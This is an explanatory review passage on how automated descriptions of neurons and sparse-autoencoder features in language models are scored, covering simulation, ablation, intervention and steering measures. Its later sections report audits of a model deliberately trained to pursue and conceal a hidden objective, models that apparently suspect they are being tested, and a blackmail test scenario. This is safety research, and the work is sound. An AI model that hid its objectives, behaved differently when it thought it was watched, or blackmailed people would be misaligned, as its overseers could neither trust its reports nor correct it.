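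SAE features might suit those methods better, since each feature is meant to stand for one thing, and people can often see what it is. Paulo and Belrose picked out the odd text for most features in their intruder test, without a description. EleutherAI also reports that language models' descriptions of features are similar to those people write. Neither result shows that a person could tell from the description alone which new texts activate the feature. Detection would be an easy test to give people, because it already consists of one yes-or-no judgment per text.

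### Who the reader is

All this effort may seem misplaced if people will never read the descriptions. OpenAI presented its method as a step toward automating alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. It eventually wants models to form and test hypotheses as a human researcher would. Nobody will read all 307,200 descriptions of GPT-2's neurons, let alone 34 million descriptions of one SAE's features. OpenAI also suggests that some neurons may represent concepts that people don't understand or have no words for. If only another model will read the description of such a neuron, the description is good if it works for that model, and rewriting it for people could only lose information.

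The reply is that the models are the ones being examined. OpenAI's stated purpose is to find safety problems, including dishonesty, in its largest models. If one model reads the descriptions and reports that another is honest, somebody has to decide whether to believe the report, and they can check it only if they can follow at least some of the evidence. A high simulation score doesn't help much, because it comes from the same kind of model that wrote the report.

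People can test a random sample of descriptions instead of reading them all. If people couldn't use 2 percent of the descriptions, a sample of 150 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those. At the image study's cost of $2.16 per description, testing the sample would cost $324. Sampling would catch a common problem but could easily miss the feature that matters most in a safety investigation, so a person would have to examine that feature separately, along with the texts that activate it.

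*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* questions whether ordinary language suits either kind of reader. Atkinson and Feucht note that many of the best-scoring descriptions are extremely vague. Researchers could train explainers to write more precisely, but readers would then need training to interpret the descriptions, and much of the appeal of plain English would be lost. The paper suggests that a programming language might be better. A program gives the same predictions whoever runs it, so the score would no longer depend on a simulator. This would work well for a neuron that counts brackets, and a program could list the 50 capitals for the neuron that responds to "is" after a state capital. However, it is hard to imagine a short program that could detect sarcasm.

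*Automating interpretability with agents*, which uses AI agents to describe SAE features, names correctness and human interpretability as its two main goals. It limits each description to one or two brief sentences to keep it readable. This limit is easy to enforce, but even a description of a few words, like the baseball one at the start of this section, may not let a reader predict anything.

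## Predicting activations and predicting what the model does

Someone who can predict a neuron's activations perfectly may still be unable to predict what the model will write next. Hase and Bansal asked participants to predict a classifier's output, whereas simulation scoring, detection and fuzzing test predictions about the activations of a single neuron or feature. None of these three methods tests whether those activations affect the model's output.

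An explanation can predict when a neuron activates without predicting how the neuron affects the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. Switching it off would cause missing capitals if it prepares capital letters, a wrong count if it counts sentences, and no change if it has no effect. Its simulation score would be the same in all three cases. OpenAI also warns that high-scoring descriptions could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only capture a correlation.

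### The ablation score

OpenAI's paper has a second score that does involve the output. While the subject model reads a text, a program replaces the neuron's true activations with the ones the simulator predicted from the description. The rest of the model runs as usual and gives every possible next token a probability. If the description is good, these probabilities should stay close to those of the untouched model. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

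ablation score = 1 − E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))]

Here m(x) is the unmodified model's next-token probabilities on text x. m(x, n = s(x)) is the probabilities when neuron n's activations are replaced with the simulated ones, and m(x, n = μ) is the probabilities when they are replaced with the neuron's average activation μ at every token. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 when they are identical. AvgJSD is its average over the tokens of a text, and E is the average over texts.

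Suppose fixing the neuron at its average changes the output by 0.020 on this measure, and replacing its activations with the simulated ones changes it by 0.005. The score is then 1 − 0.005/0.020 = 0.75. A score of 1 means the simulated activations preserve the output exactly, and 0 means they do no better than the constant average. If the simulated activations changed the output by 0.030, the score would be −0.5, and the average would have been a better substitute. A negative score can come from a wrong description, or from a correct one whose predictions are all far too large.

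Atkinson and Feucht call the ablation score the gold standard, but OpenAI mostly used the correlation. The ablation score takes a lot of compute because the subject model has to run again with each description's simulated activations, while the correlation needs only stored numbers. OpenAI also found that the correlation was a reasonable proxy for the ablation score.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* computed both scores for ResNet-50, an image classifier. The study measured output change by the classifier's error on labeled images instead of the JSD, and fitted the scale of the simulated activations beforehand. These are the averages for neurons in the last block of layers:

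| Method of description | Correlation r | Ablation score | 1 − √(1 − r²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Linear Explanations, from image labels | 0.292 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| Linear Explanations, from SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.073 | 0.074 |

(Network Dissection is an older method that matches neurons to labeled objects in images.)

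The study found a clear quadratic relationship between the two scores. The last column comes from a rough calculation that would explain this. When predictions with correlation r are scaled as well as possible, their typical error is √(1 − r²) times the error from always predicting the average. If the change in output is proportional to that error, the ablation score should be 1 − √(1 − r²), or about r²/2 for small correlations. The two best methods fit this closely. The others score somewhat higher, perhaps because the scores are averages over neurons that differ widely.

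The correlation is therefore a reasonable proxy for ranking methods, but it greatly overstates how well descriptions preserve the output. With the best method here, the average correlation was 0.377, yet replacing the real activations with those predicted from the descriptions disturbed the output only 7 percent less than replacing them with a constant average. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* reports that most of OpenAI's descriptions likewise had ablation scores very close to 0 on random texts.

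The same study found that the inputs used to write descriptions account for little of a neuron's effect. The researchers set each ResNet-50 neuron to zero in turn and recorded how the classifier's accuracy and error changed on 50,000 images. The 100 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for an average of 1.5 percent of its total effect. The top tenth of images accounted for 31 percent and the top half for 77 percent. Strong activations matter more per image, but a description that fits only the top 100 images leaves nearly all of the neuron's effect unexplained.

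Even a perfect ablation score doesn't show what the periods neuron does, because restoring the correct activations would preserve the output whether the neuron affects capital letters or a sentence count. The score also doesn't measure how important a neuron is. It is divided by the neuron's own effect, so a neuron that barely changes the output and one that changes it a lot can both score 0.9.

### Two claims in one description

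A description such as "years between 2000 and 2003" could mean that a neuron activates on mentions of those years and nothing else. It could also mean that the model relies on the neuron to represent the year, in which case changing the neuron's activation should change what the model writes about the year. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests both claims on OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons.

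For the first claim, the researchers sampled 300 of about 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. To test whether a neuron activates on everything its description covers, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. To test whether it also activates on anything else, they searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated it and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fit the description. They checked the results by hand and removed mistakes and ambiguous cases.

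This test produced the precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 mentioned earlier, with an average F1-score of 0.56. When the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons, F1 fell to zero, so the original descriptions contained information about their neurons. Descriptions of a word's form, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

One neuron, described as "days of the week", activated on "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening". But the researchers found that it tended to miss days that did not follow "on", and that it also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Another neuron, supposedly for "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", responded about as strongly to "drastic", "enormous" and "profound". In a sample of 100 descriptions that left out something the neuron activated on, at least six of the errors involved opposites. Most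 involved words with no clear connection to the description.

The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero as active. A description therefore lost recall if it missed weak responses, which OpenAI's explainer had seldom seen. The researchers also report a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the simulation score, but all 300 neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range leaves little room for a correlation.

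### Swapping activations

For the second claim, the researchers needed tasks in which the output depends on the concept. One of their examples is the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which a model should continue with 2024. The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the model on the base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
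3. Check whether the model now answers 2001, as it would for the source prompt.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of prompts and report the share of successes.

If the neuron carries the year, the swap should make the model continue as though the base prompt had mentioned 2000. If the model still answers 2024, the neuron evidently doesn't carry the year in a way the model uses for this task.

A model may spread a concept over many neurons, so the researchers also swapped groups of neurons at once. They chose six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which together cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's descriptions. Each concept had two tasks, such as naming a country's capital or converting miles to kilometers, and GPT-2 XL could solve all of them before any swapping. For each task they made 256 pairs of prompts, then swapped between 1 and 100 percent of the neurons in the tested layers,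 starting with those that OpenAI's descriptions and scores linked most strongly to the concept.

On most tasks, neurons chosen this way had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, though the descriptions did better than chance for numbers. A third method, which ignored the descriptions, did far better on every task. It chose the neurons that were most active on the relevant tokens in the test prompts and least active on other tokens. In the first layer of GPT-2 XL, the top 20 percent of neurons by this measure (1,280 of 6,400) produced 80 percent of the full effect. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behavior.

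The third method's success shows that the tasks could detect useful neurons, although this method had an advantage because it selected neurons using the test prompts themselves. OpenAI had never claimed that its descriptions were causal. But anyone using them to choose which neurons to edit, in order to change how GPT-2 XL handles locations, would have done about as well choosing at random.

### Running the prediction backwards

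OpenAI based its descriptions on the texts that activate a neuron, which may be the wrong basis for describing some units. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. The feature is active wherever such words are likely to come next, and the texts where this happens have little else in common. Describing those texts would require explaining how the model predicts that reputation will come up, whereas one word is enough to describe the feature's effect.

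Paulo and colleagues therefore also wrote descriptions from effects. A program increased a feature's activation on ten prompts, and the explainer saw which next tokens became more probable. To score the resulting description, the program took 30 other prompts and let the subject model continue each one by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature increased. The scorer, a small Llama model, then computed the probability of the description after reading each continuation. The intervention score is the average gain:

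S = E[ln p(description | altered text)] − E[ln p(description | normal text)]

If the description "reputation" has probability 0.001 after the normal text and 0.02 after the altered text, the gain is ln 20 ≈ 3.0. This scorer predicts the description from the behavior, the reverse of what a simulator does.

A very large increase in a feature's activation could make the model repeat one word endlessly, which would be easy to describe but wouldn't reveal much about the feature's normal role. So the researchers compared features only at equal strength, measured by how far the next-token probabilities moved from normal. They calculated this with the KL divergence, the same kind of measure as the error score in ALMANACS.

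Features of a trained SAE had higher intervention scores than features of an SAE with random weights, and real descriptions scored higher than shuffled ones. Scores rose in later layers, which are closer to the output. A feature's intervention score correlated slightly negatively with its fuzzing score, so features that are harder to describe by their inputs tend to be a little easier to describe by their effects.

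However, this comparison used two different descriptions of each feature. Fuzzing tested a description based on the feature's inputs, while intervention scoring tested one based on its effects. The negative correlation therefore doesn't show that good input descriptions are bad at predicting effects.

### Scoring the same description both ways

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) gave each description both kinds of test. They sampled about 12,000 units, mostly SAE features, from four models.

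In the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passes if the first five produce the higher average activation. In the output test, the subject model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", while a program holds the unit's activation at several high values. The program then repeats this for two randomly chosen units. GPT-4o mini reads the description and picks which of the three sets of texts matches it, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

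The study compared the usual descriptions, which come from top-activating texts, with two kinds that come from effects:

- VocabProj multiplies the unit's direction v by W, the matrix the model uses to turn its final activity into a score for every token: w = W · LayerNorm(v). LayerNorm is the model's own rescaling step. The explainer sees the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and the method needs only this one multiplication.
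- TokenChange raises the unit's activation on 32 short random texts and records which tokens' scores change most on average.

Descriptions based on top-activating texts scored highest on the input test, and descriptions based on effects usually scored highest on the output test. The differences were often 15 to 30 percentage points. Descriptions that combined both sources generally did best, and for Gemma 2 they beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests.

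For one set of neurons, the researchers also tested descriptions selected from several candidates by simulation score, much as in the collection Arora and colleagues used. These did better than every other kind on the input test, which, like the simulation score, concerns what activates a neuron. On the output test, they still did worse than descriptions based on the neurons' effects.

A description based on what activates a feature and one based on the feature's effects can complement each other. One feature activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, and increasing it makes the model write about war. Together, these suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two descriptions for 100 features that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar in 41 cases, combined into a fuller account in 23, and had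 no clear relation in 13. In the other 23, the description based on effects was a broader version of the one based on activations.

Describing features by their effects also helped to activate ones that had seemed permanently inactive. For 1,850 such features in Gemma 2, the researchers wrote prompts based on the tokens each feature promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62 percent of the features in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to, and 9 percent of the features in another part of the model. Often a single well-chosen token was enough. A method that relies on top-activating texts can't describe a feature if no text in the collection activates it.

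Describing a neuron by its effects would settle some versions of the periods example. If the neuron prepares a capital letter, raising its activation should favor capitalized tokens, and TokenChange would show this. If it counts sentences, its effect may depend on the count so far and not show up in a list of favored tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may struggle with features that can't be expressed naturally in words, such as those that track position. They also describe the output test as fairly noisy. It only requires a judge to recognize a theme in text that the model produces under unusual conditions, not to predict the model's exact words.

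### High scores for models that have learned nothing

If good descriptions of units meant that researchers understood what a model had learned, descriptions of an untrained model should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on several variants:

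- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread;
- the same, but with the original embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens at the model's input and output;
- a control, in which the model kept its trained weights but each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared.

A language model described 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions with fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. The control scored near chance. The trained and randomized versions differed more in the smallest models, and an earlier Anthropic study had found clearly different scores for trained and random one-layer models.

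Chen had found that the position of the marks in fuzzing items can reveal the answers. The scorer is unlikely to have relied on this, because the control would then probably have scored well too, and it scored near chance.

A better explanation is that many features of a randomized model respond to one particular word. A random network still gives every occurrence of "dog" the same starting numbers, and multiplying those numbers by random weights doesn't erase the difference from other words. An SAE can then recover a feature that is active on "dog", and "the word dog" is a correct description of it. Heap and colleagues showed with small artificial examples that random networks can preserve this kind of structure in their inputs and may strengthen it, but they didn't determine which effect matters more in language models.

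They checked this with the entropy of each feature's activity over different tokens:

H = −Σₜ pₜ ln pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, in the texts that activate it most. A feature that responds only to "dog" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of ln 4 ≈ 1.4. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features represent more abstract things. In the randomized models, it was mostly lower and did not rise in this way. The control had high entropy throughout because its tokens had no consistent embeddings. Entropy is only a rough sign of abstractness, since a feature that responds to unrelated words at random also has high entropy.

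The fuzzing scores were right that the descriptions fit the features. But the features belonged to a model whose output is essentially random, so no description could help anyone predict anything sensible about the model. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score isn't enough evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, not that SAEs fail on trained models. They recommend using randomized models as a routine baseline.

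*SAEBench* (2025) made a similar comparison using Pythia-1B. Descriptions of the trained model's features again scored only slightly higher than those of the random model's. The trained model's features were clearly better on most of the benchmark's supervised tests, which use labeled data to check whether features capture known concepts. The random model scored higher on one of these tests, which checks whether changing the features for one concept affects only that concept.

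The benchmark also shows that the comparison is hard to make fair. A simple classifier reading the model's full activity, without any SAE, reached 94 percent accuracy on the trained model and 84 percent on the random one, so some of the trained SAE's advantage may come from better input. The 84 percent result also shows that a network retains a lot of information about a text even when it has learned nothing.

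For their random baseline, Paulo and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized only the SAE. The median fuzzing score was 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained SAE. Fuzzing can therefore distinguish a trained SAE from a random one, even though in large models it hardly distinguishes a trained language model from a random one.

### Predicting answers from a model's own explanations

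Another line of research continued to test predictions of the model's output. Researchers ask a language model a question, have it explain its answer, and test whether the explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues give the example of a model that answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the new answer is correct.

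They measured precision, the share of such expectations that the model's answers meet, and generality, the variety of questions to which an explanation applies. Precision leaves out questions that the explanation doesn't settle, so an explanation that applied to almost nothing could get a perfect score on precision alone. The explanations of GPT-4 and other models had low precision on factual questions and on judging which of two texts people would prefer, and more plausible explanations were not more precise.

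Precision still counts answers that a reader could have guessed without the explanation. Mayne et al. and Hong and Roth both subtracted those guesses and found that explanations still improved language models' predictions. Hong and Roth's human volunteers gained far less, though the sample was small and the true gain for people could be larger. Even so, a large gain for a language model is poor evidence that a person would gain a similar amount.

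Unlike the simulation score, these studies test whether a reader has learned something about the model's behavior, because the reader has to predict its answers. They show much less about its inner workings. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, explanations borrowed from another model helped readers almost as much as the model's own, so most of the benefit came from a plausible line of reasoning for the answer.

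The two approaches also rely on different evidence. A self-explanation is an output of the model being examined, so a model that had learned to hide a motive could write explanations that predict its answers well on ordinary questions but omit the cases where the motive matters. A description of a neuron is based on measured activations rather than the model's account of itself, which is a large part of its appeal for safety research. But to use the description as a warning about the model's behavior, researchers also need to know how the neuron affects the output, which the simulation score doesn't test.

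## Whether a high score helps with a real task

Someone who audits a language model for dishonesty has a specific question and will act on the answer. Tests with people usually had some connection to such a question. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's most demanding evaluations, doctors make real diagnoses using explanations. SimEvals also started from a specific question, such as whether a model had learned from faulty data.

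Researchers rarely tie scores for neuron and feature descriptions to such a question. They use the scores to compare SAE designs, to choose between explainers or candidate descriptions, and to label features for people who browse them on sites like Neuronpedia. To choose between candidates, researchers only need to rank a few descriptions of the same unit on the same texts, although even these rankings were often unstable in Chen's data. A person browsing needs to know whether a particular description is right, but *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that scores for single features change a great deal with the choice of texts. A comparison of SAE designs uses the average over many features, which is steadier, but the average can be good even when the description of the feature someone needs is bad.

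### An average over a thousand features

*SAEBench* applies eight measures to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Its score for descriptions is a form of detection. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen features, GPT-4o mini writes a description and then predicts which of 14 texts activate the feature. Two are the texts that activate it most strongly, two others are drawn with a preference for strong activations, and ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions.

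If none of the ten random texts activates the feature, a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right 71 percent of the time. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured an average score of 0.839 for a widely used SAE with about 65,000 features, which is only about 44 percent of the way from 0.71 to a perfect score.

As the SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, the score generally rose, but most designs got worse at separating concepts. One test of this uses a classifier that should recognize professions but has also learned to rely on gender. The test switches off a fixed number of the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. SAEBench suggests that larger SAEs may split a concept into many narrow features. Each narrow feature may be easy to describe, but removing the whole concept then requires finding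 more of them. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow features at the same time and generally improved on the gender test as it grew.

An average score also gives little information about the specific feature an investigation depends on. Suppose an auditor needs one particular feature out of 65,000. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 1.5 percent chance of including it. Even if the sample includes it, a drop in its score from 1 to 0.5 would lower the average by only 0.0005.

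### Telling similar designs apart

Most progress on SAEs comes from small changes to a design, so a useful score has to detect small differences. Chanin first checked how much the score varies when nothing about the SAE changes. Five runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of s = 0.004. For two SAEs scored once each, the smallest difference that is reliable at the 95 percent level is then

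|Δ| = 2.776 · s · √2 ≈ 0.016

By this test, the score is quite precise. This is compatible with the unstable scores in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, because much of the noise in individual feature scores cancels out over 1,000 features.

Chanin then trained four versions of the Matryoshka SAE that differed only in their number of nested levels. Chanin trained each version three times with different seeds and scored every run at ten points during training. Seven of the 34 measures showed differences between versions that chance could not easily explain, but the score for descriptions did not. If a researcher trained each version once and picked the one with the best-scoring descriptions, the choice would probably depend on the random seed rather than the number of levels.

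Chanin also built artificial data in which the true features are known, and compared several SAEBench measures with how well an SAE recovered those features. The score for descriptions could not be included because the artificial features have no meaning to describe, so its precision is better established than its validity.

### Do SAEs with better descriptions steer better?

Steering is a use of features for which success is fairly easy to measure. While a model writes, a program adds a feature's direction to the model's internal activity, which should make the text express the feature's concept:

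x′ = x + α · m · v

Here x is the model's activity, v is the feature's direction, m is a scale such as the feature's highest activation, and α sets the strength.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs to find out whether those with higher description scores also steer better. There were 30 for each of three open models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. The researchers took the description score from SAEBench. For the steering score, they sampled 100 features from each SAE and had the model follow ten instructions at six strengths. Five instructions served to choose the best strength and the other five to test it. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read as fluent English (F). The steering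 score is the harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A text that fails completely on any of the three gets a 0, so a model that just repeats "cake" forever earns nothing.

Wang and colleagues compared the two scores using Kendall's τ. For each of the 4,005 possible pairs of SAEs, they checked whether the SAE with the higher description score also had the higher steering score. τ is the number of pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It was 0.298, with a 95 percent interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher description score was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

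The relationship depended on how many features were active per token:

| Active features per token | τ |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Researchers mostly use SAEs with 20 to 200 active features, so the score may be more informative in practice than the overall figure suggests. But each row uses only 15 SAEs, and only the first value is clearly different from zero. These SAEs come from three models, so part of the agreement may reflect differences between the models rather than between the SAEs. The average over all six rows is 0.17, with an interval that includes zero.

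### Choosing the features that steer

Many features hardly steer at all. The average steering score was between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2 for the three models, so Wang and colleagues looked for a way to choose better features. Their method strengthens one feature and measures how the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changes:

Cₖ = −(1/k) Σ ln pⱼ, over the k most likely tokens

ΔCₖ = Cₖ with the feature strengthened − Cₖ without

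They ranked features by the absolute value of ΔCₖ, tested groups from this ranking, and kept the group that steered best for each SAE. The average steering score rose from 0.171 to 0.399 for Qwen and from 0.142 to 0.289 for the larger Gemma model. The method measures only a feature's effect on the output and does not use descriptions.

After this selection, the association with the description score disappeared (τ was −0.069, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07). Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the features that steer best. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the second comparison used each SAE's percentage gain from the selection instead of its steering score. If one SAE's steering score rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40, the second steers better both before and after, but its gain is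 100 percent and the first one's is 200 percent. If SAEs with better descriptions start with higher steering scores, they could easily show smaller percentage gains and still be the better choice.

The description score was also an average over the whole SAE, including features that the selection had discarded. So the study shows that this average only weakly predicts which SAE will steer well, and does not predict how much an SAE will gain from selection. It does not show whether a well-described feature steers better than a badly described one.

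### Finding a hidden objective

An audit is closer to what safety researchers want descriptions for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), AI agents investigated a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. Its training texts included documents about a made-up Oxford study that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. These included a liking for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

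The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model. Depending on the condition, it could also search the training data, look at SAE features, or use a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA describes all of a model's activity at one token in a few short paragraphs, while an SAE description covers a single feature. An audit succeeded if the agent established in its report that the model knew these preferences were documented flaws in reward models.

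Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer, and read that this was a case of "known reward model biases". NLAs also helped agents that could search the full training data, but not agents that could search only the early training data, where the fake study was easy to find.

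SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. They had features for individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that ties the preferences together. Description scores cannot detect this failure. If "chocolate in recipes" accurately describes its feature, it would score well in detection, and the average over an SAE's features leaves out any feature the SAE never learned. In an earlier version of this audit, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the fake documents and failed with one trained without them, so success depended on which features the SAE had learned.

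The comparison was somewhat uneven because the NLA, unlike the SAE, began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained some information about the fake study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also adjusted the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, though that could have helped agents with either tool.

The experiment compared tools and did not vary the quality of the SAE descriptions, so it can't show whether better-scoring descriptions would have helped. A direct test would describe the same SAE features to two groups of agents, using high-scoring descriptions for one group and low-scoring descriptions for the other, and compare how often each group finds the objective.

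People have also used NLA descriptions to trace faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" in the user's message. This led researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. The descriptions helped here, but a single case without a comparison group can't show how often they would mislead researchers.

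### How the newer tools are judged

NLAs are themselves a product of a prediction test. One language model turns the activity h at a token into text, and a second model reads the text and tries to reconstruct h. Training rewards both for accuracy. With ĥ as the reconstruction and h̄ as the average activity, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

The score is 0 for always predicting the average and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The NLAs in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8. The second model acts as a simulator, except that it predicts the whole list of numbers at one token instead of one unit's activation at many tokens.

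Because the two models train together, they could develop a private code, as Lazaridou and colleagues' speaker and listener did in 2020. In early experiments, some NLAs produced garbled text while their FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both models on ordinary summaries. They then checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. FVE dropped only slightly, which suggests most of the information is in the plain meaning of the words.

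Although FVE rose during training, the quality of the writing in the descriptions steadily declined. The descriptions also made many false claims about the text the model was reading, and the rate of these stayed about the same. For example, a description might name a particular Korean king when the text was only about Korean history in general. Claims were more often right when they were about broad themes rather than specific details, or when they came up at several tokens, so the researchers read the descriptions for recurring themes.

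Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used five tests with known answers, such as whether the descriptions reveal a user's occupation. Results improved as FVE rose, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 percent. That NLA had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of the five tests. FVE may be useful for tracking one NLA through training but a poor way to compare NLAs for different models. The tests also lack a baseline without explanations. The researchers expect that a language model given only the original text would do well on all five, so they use the tests only to compare NLAs.

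Some of the most valuable claims can't be checked against a known answer. For example, NLA descriptions sometimes indicate that a model suspects it is being tested when it hasn't said so. To test these descriptions, the researchers changed things that ought to affect the suspicion and checked whether the descriptions changed too. Mentions of testing became more common when a program pushed the model's activity toward the idea of being tested, and less common when it pushed the other way. They also tended to become less common when the test questions were rewritten to look like ordinary requests. However, on a test where the model had the chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected the suspicion less often than the model stated it openly, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer.

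Success in the audit is the most direct evidence that NLAs are useful, but they may not help with other tasks. When Karvonen and colleagues gave a simulator similar tools, it did not get better at predicting how changing a prompt would affect a model's behavior.

Large interpretability teams have moved toward judging methods by tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues that researchers should validate their work on objective tasks connected to concrete safety goals. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models down into parts that people can understand. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety within 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Unlike an average score over features, such an investigation involves a particular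 user and decision.

### The case for a score without a task

Researchers often build an SAE before anyone knows what it will be used for, and they may later use the same SAE for steering, audits and browsing. A score that needs no task is available from the start and is the same for everyone. It can also cover any active feature, whereas tests based on labeled concepts examine only the small share of features that match a label.

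Speed is a weaker argument for scoring descriptions than it seems. Scoring them in SAEBench takes about nine minutes per SAE on one graphics card, which is far less work than an experiment with people. But once the setup is done, the gender test takes only six minutes, and a test of whether a few features can identify labeled concepts takes three.

The evidence supports using the score for rough, early comparisons. When Chanin compared four deliberately different SAEs, the more informative SAEBench measures ranked them broadly alike, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. Among the four similar Matryoshka versions, the correlation was only 0.08. With so little agreement, the choice of measure largely determines which SAE ranks first, so a researcher with a particular use in mind has good reason to test for that use directly.

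A measure that resembles a real task can still be unreliable. Chanin ran the gender test's procedure on artificial data and included a perfect SAE, one that recovered its share of the true features exactly. At the standard setting, which switches off ten features, 11 of 35 imperfect SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. With 500 features switched off, SAEs that recovered the true features better tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64).

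The most reliable measure in the audit was a version of the labeled-concept test that uses 113 datasets instead of the original five. It was one of the seven measures that could distinguish the Matryoshka versions, although the measured differences were small. Chanin attributes its reliability to the larger number of datasets and to more careful training of the classifiers that take the features as input.
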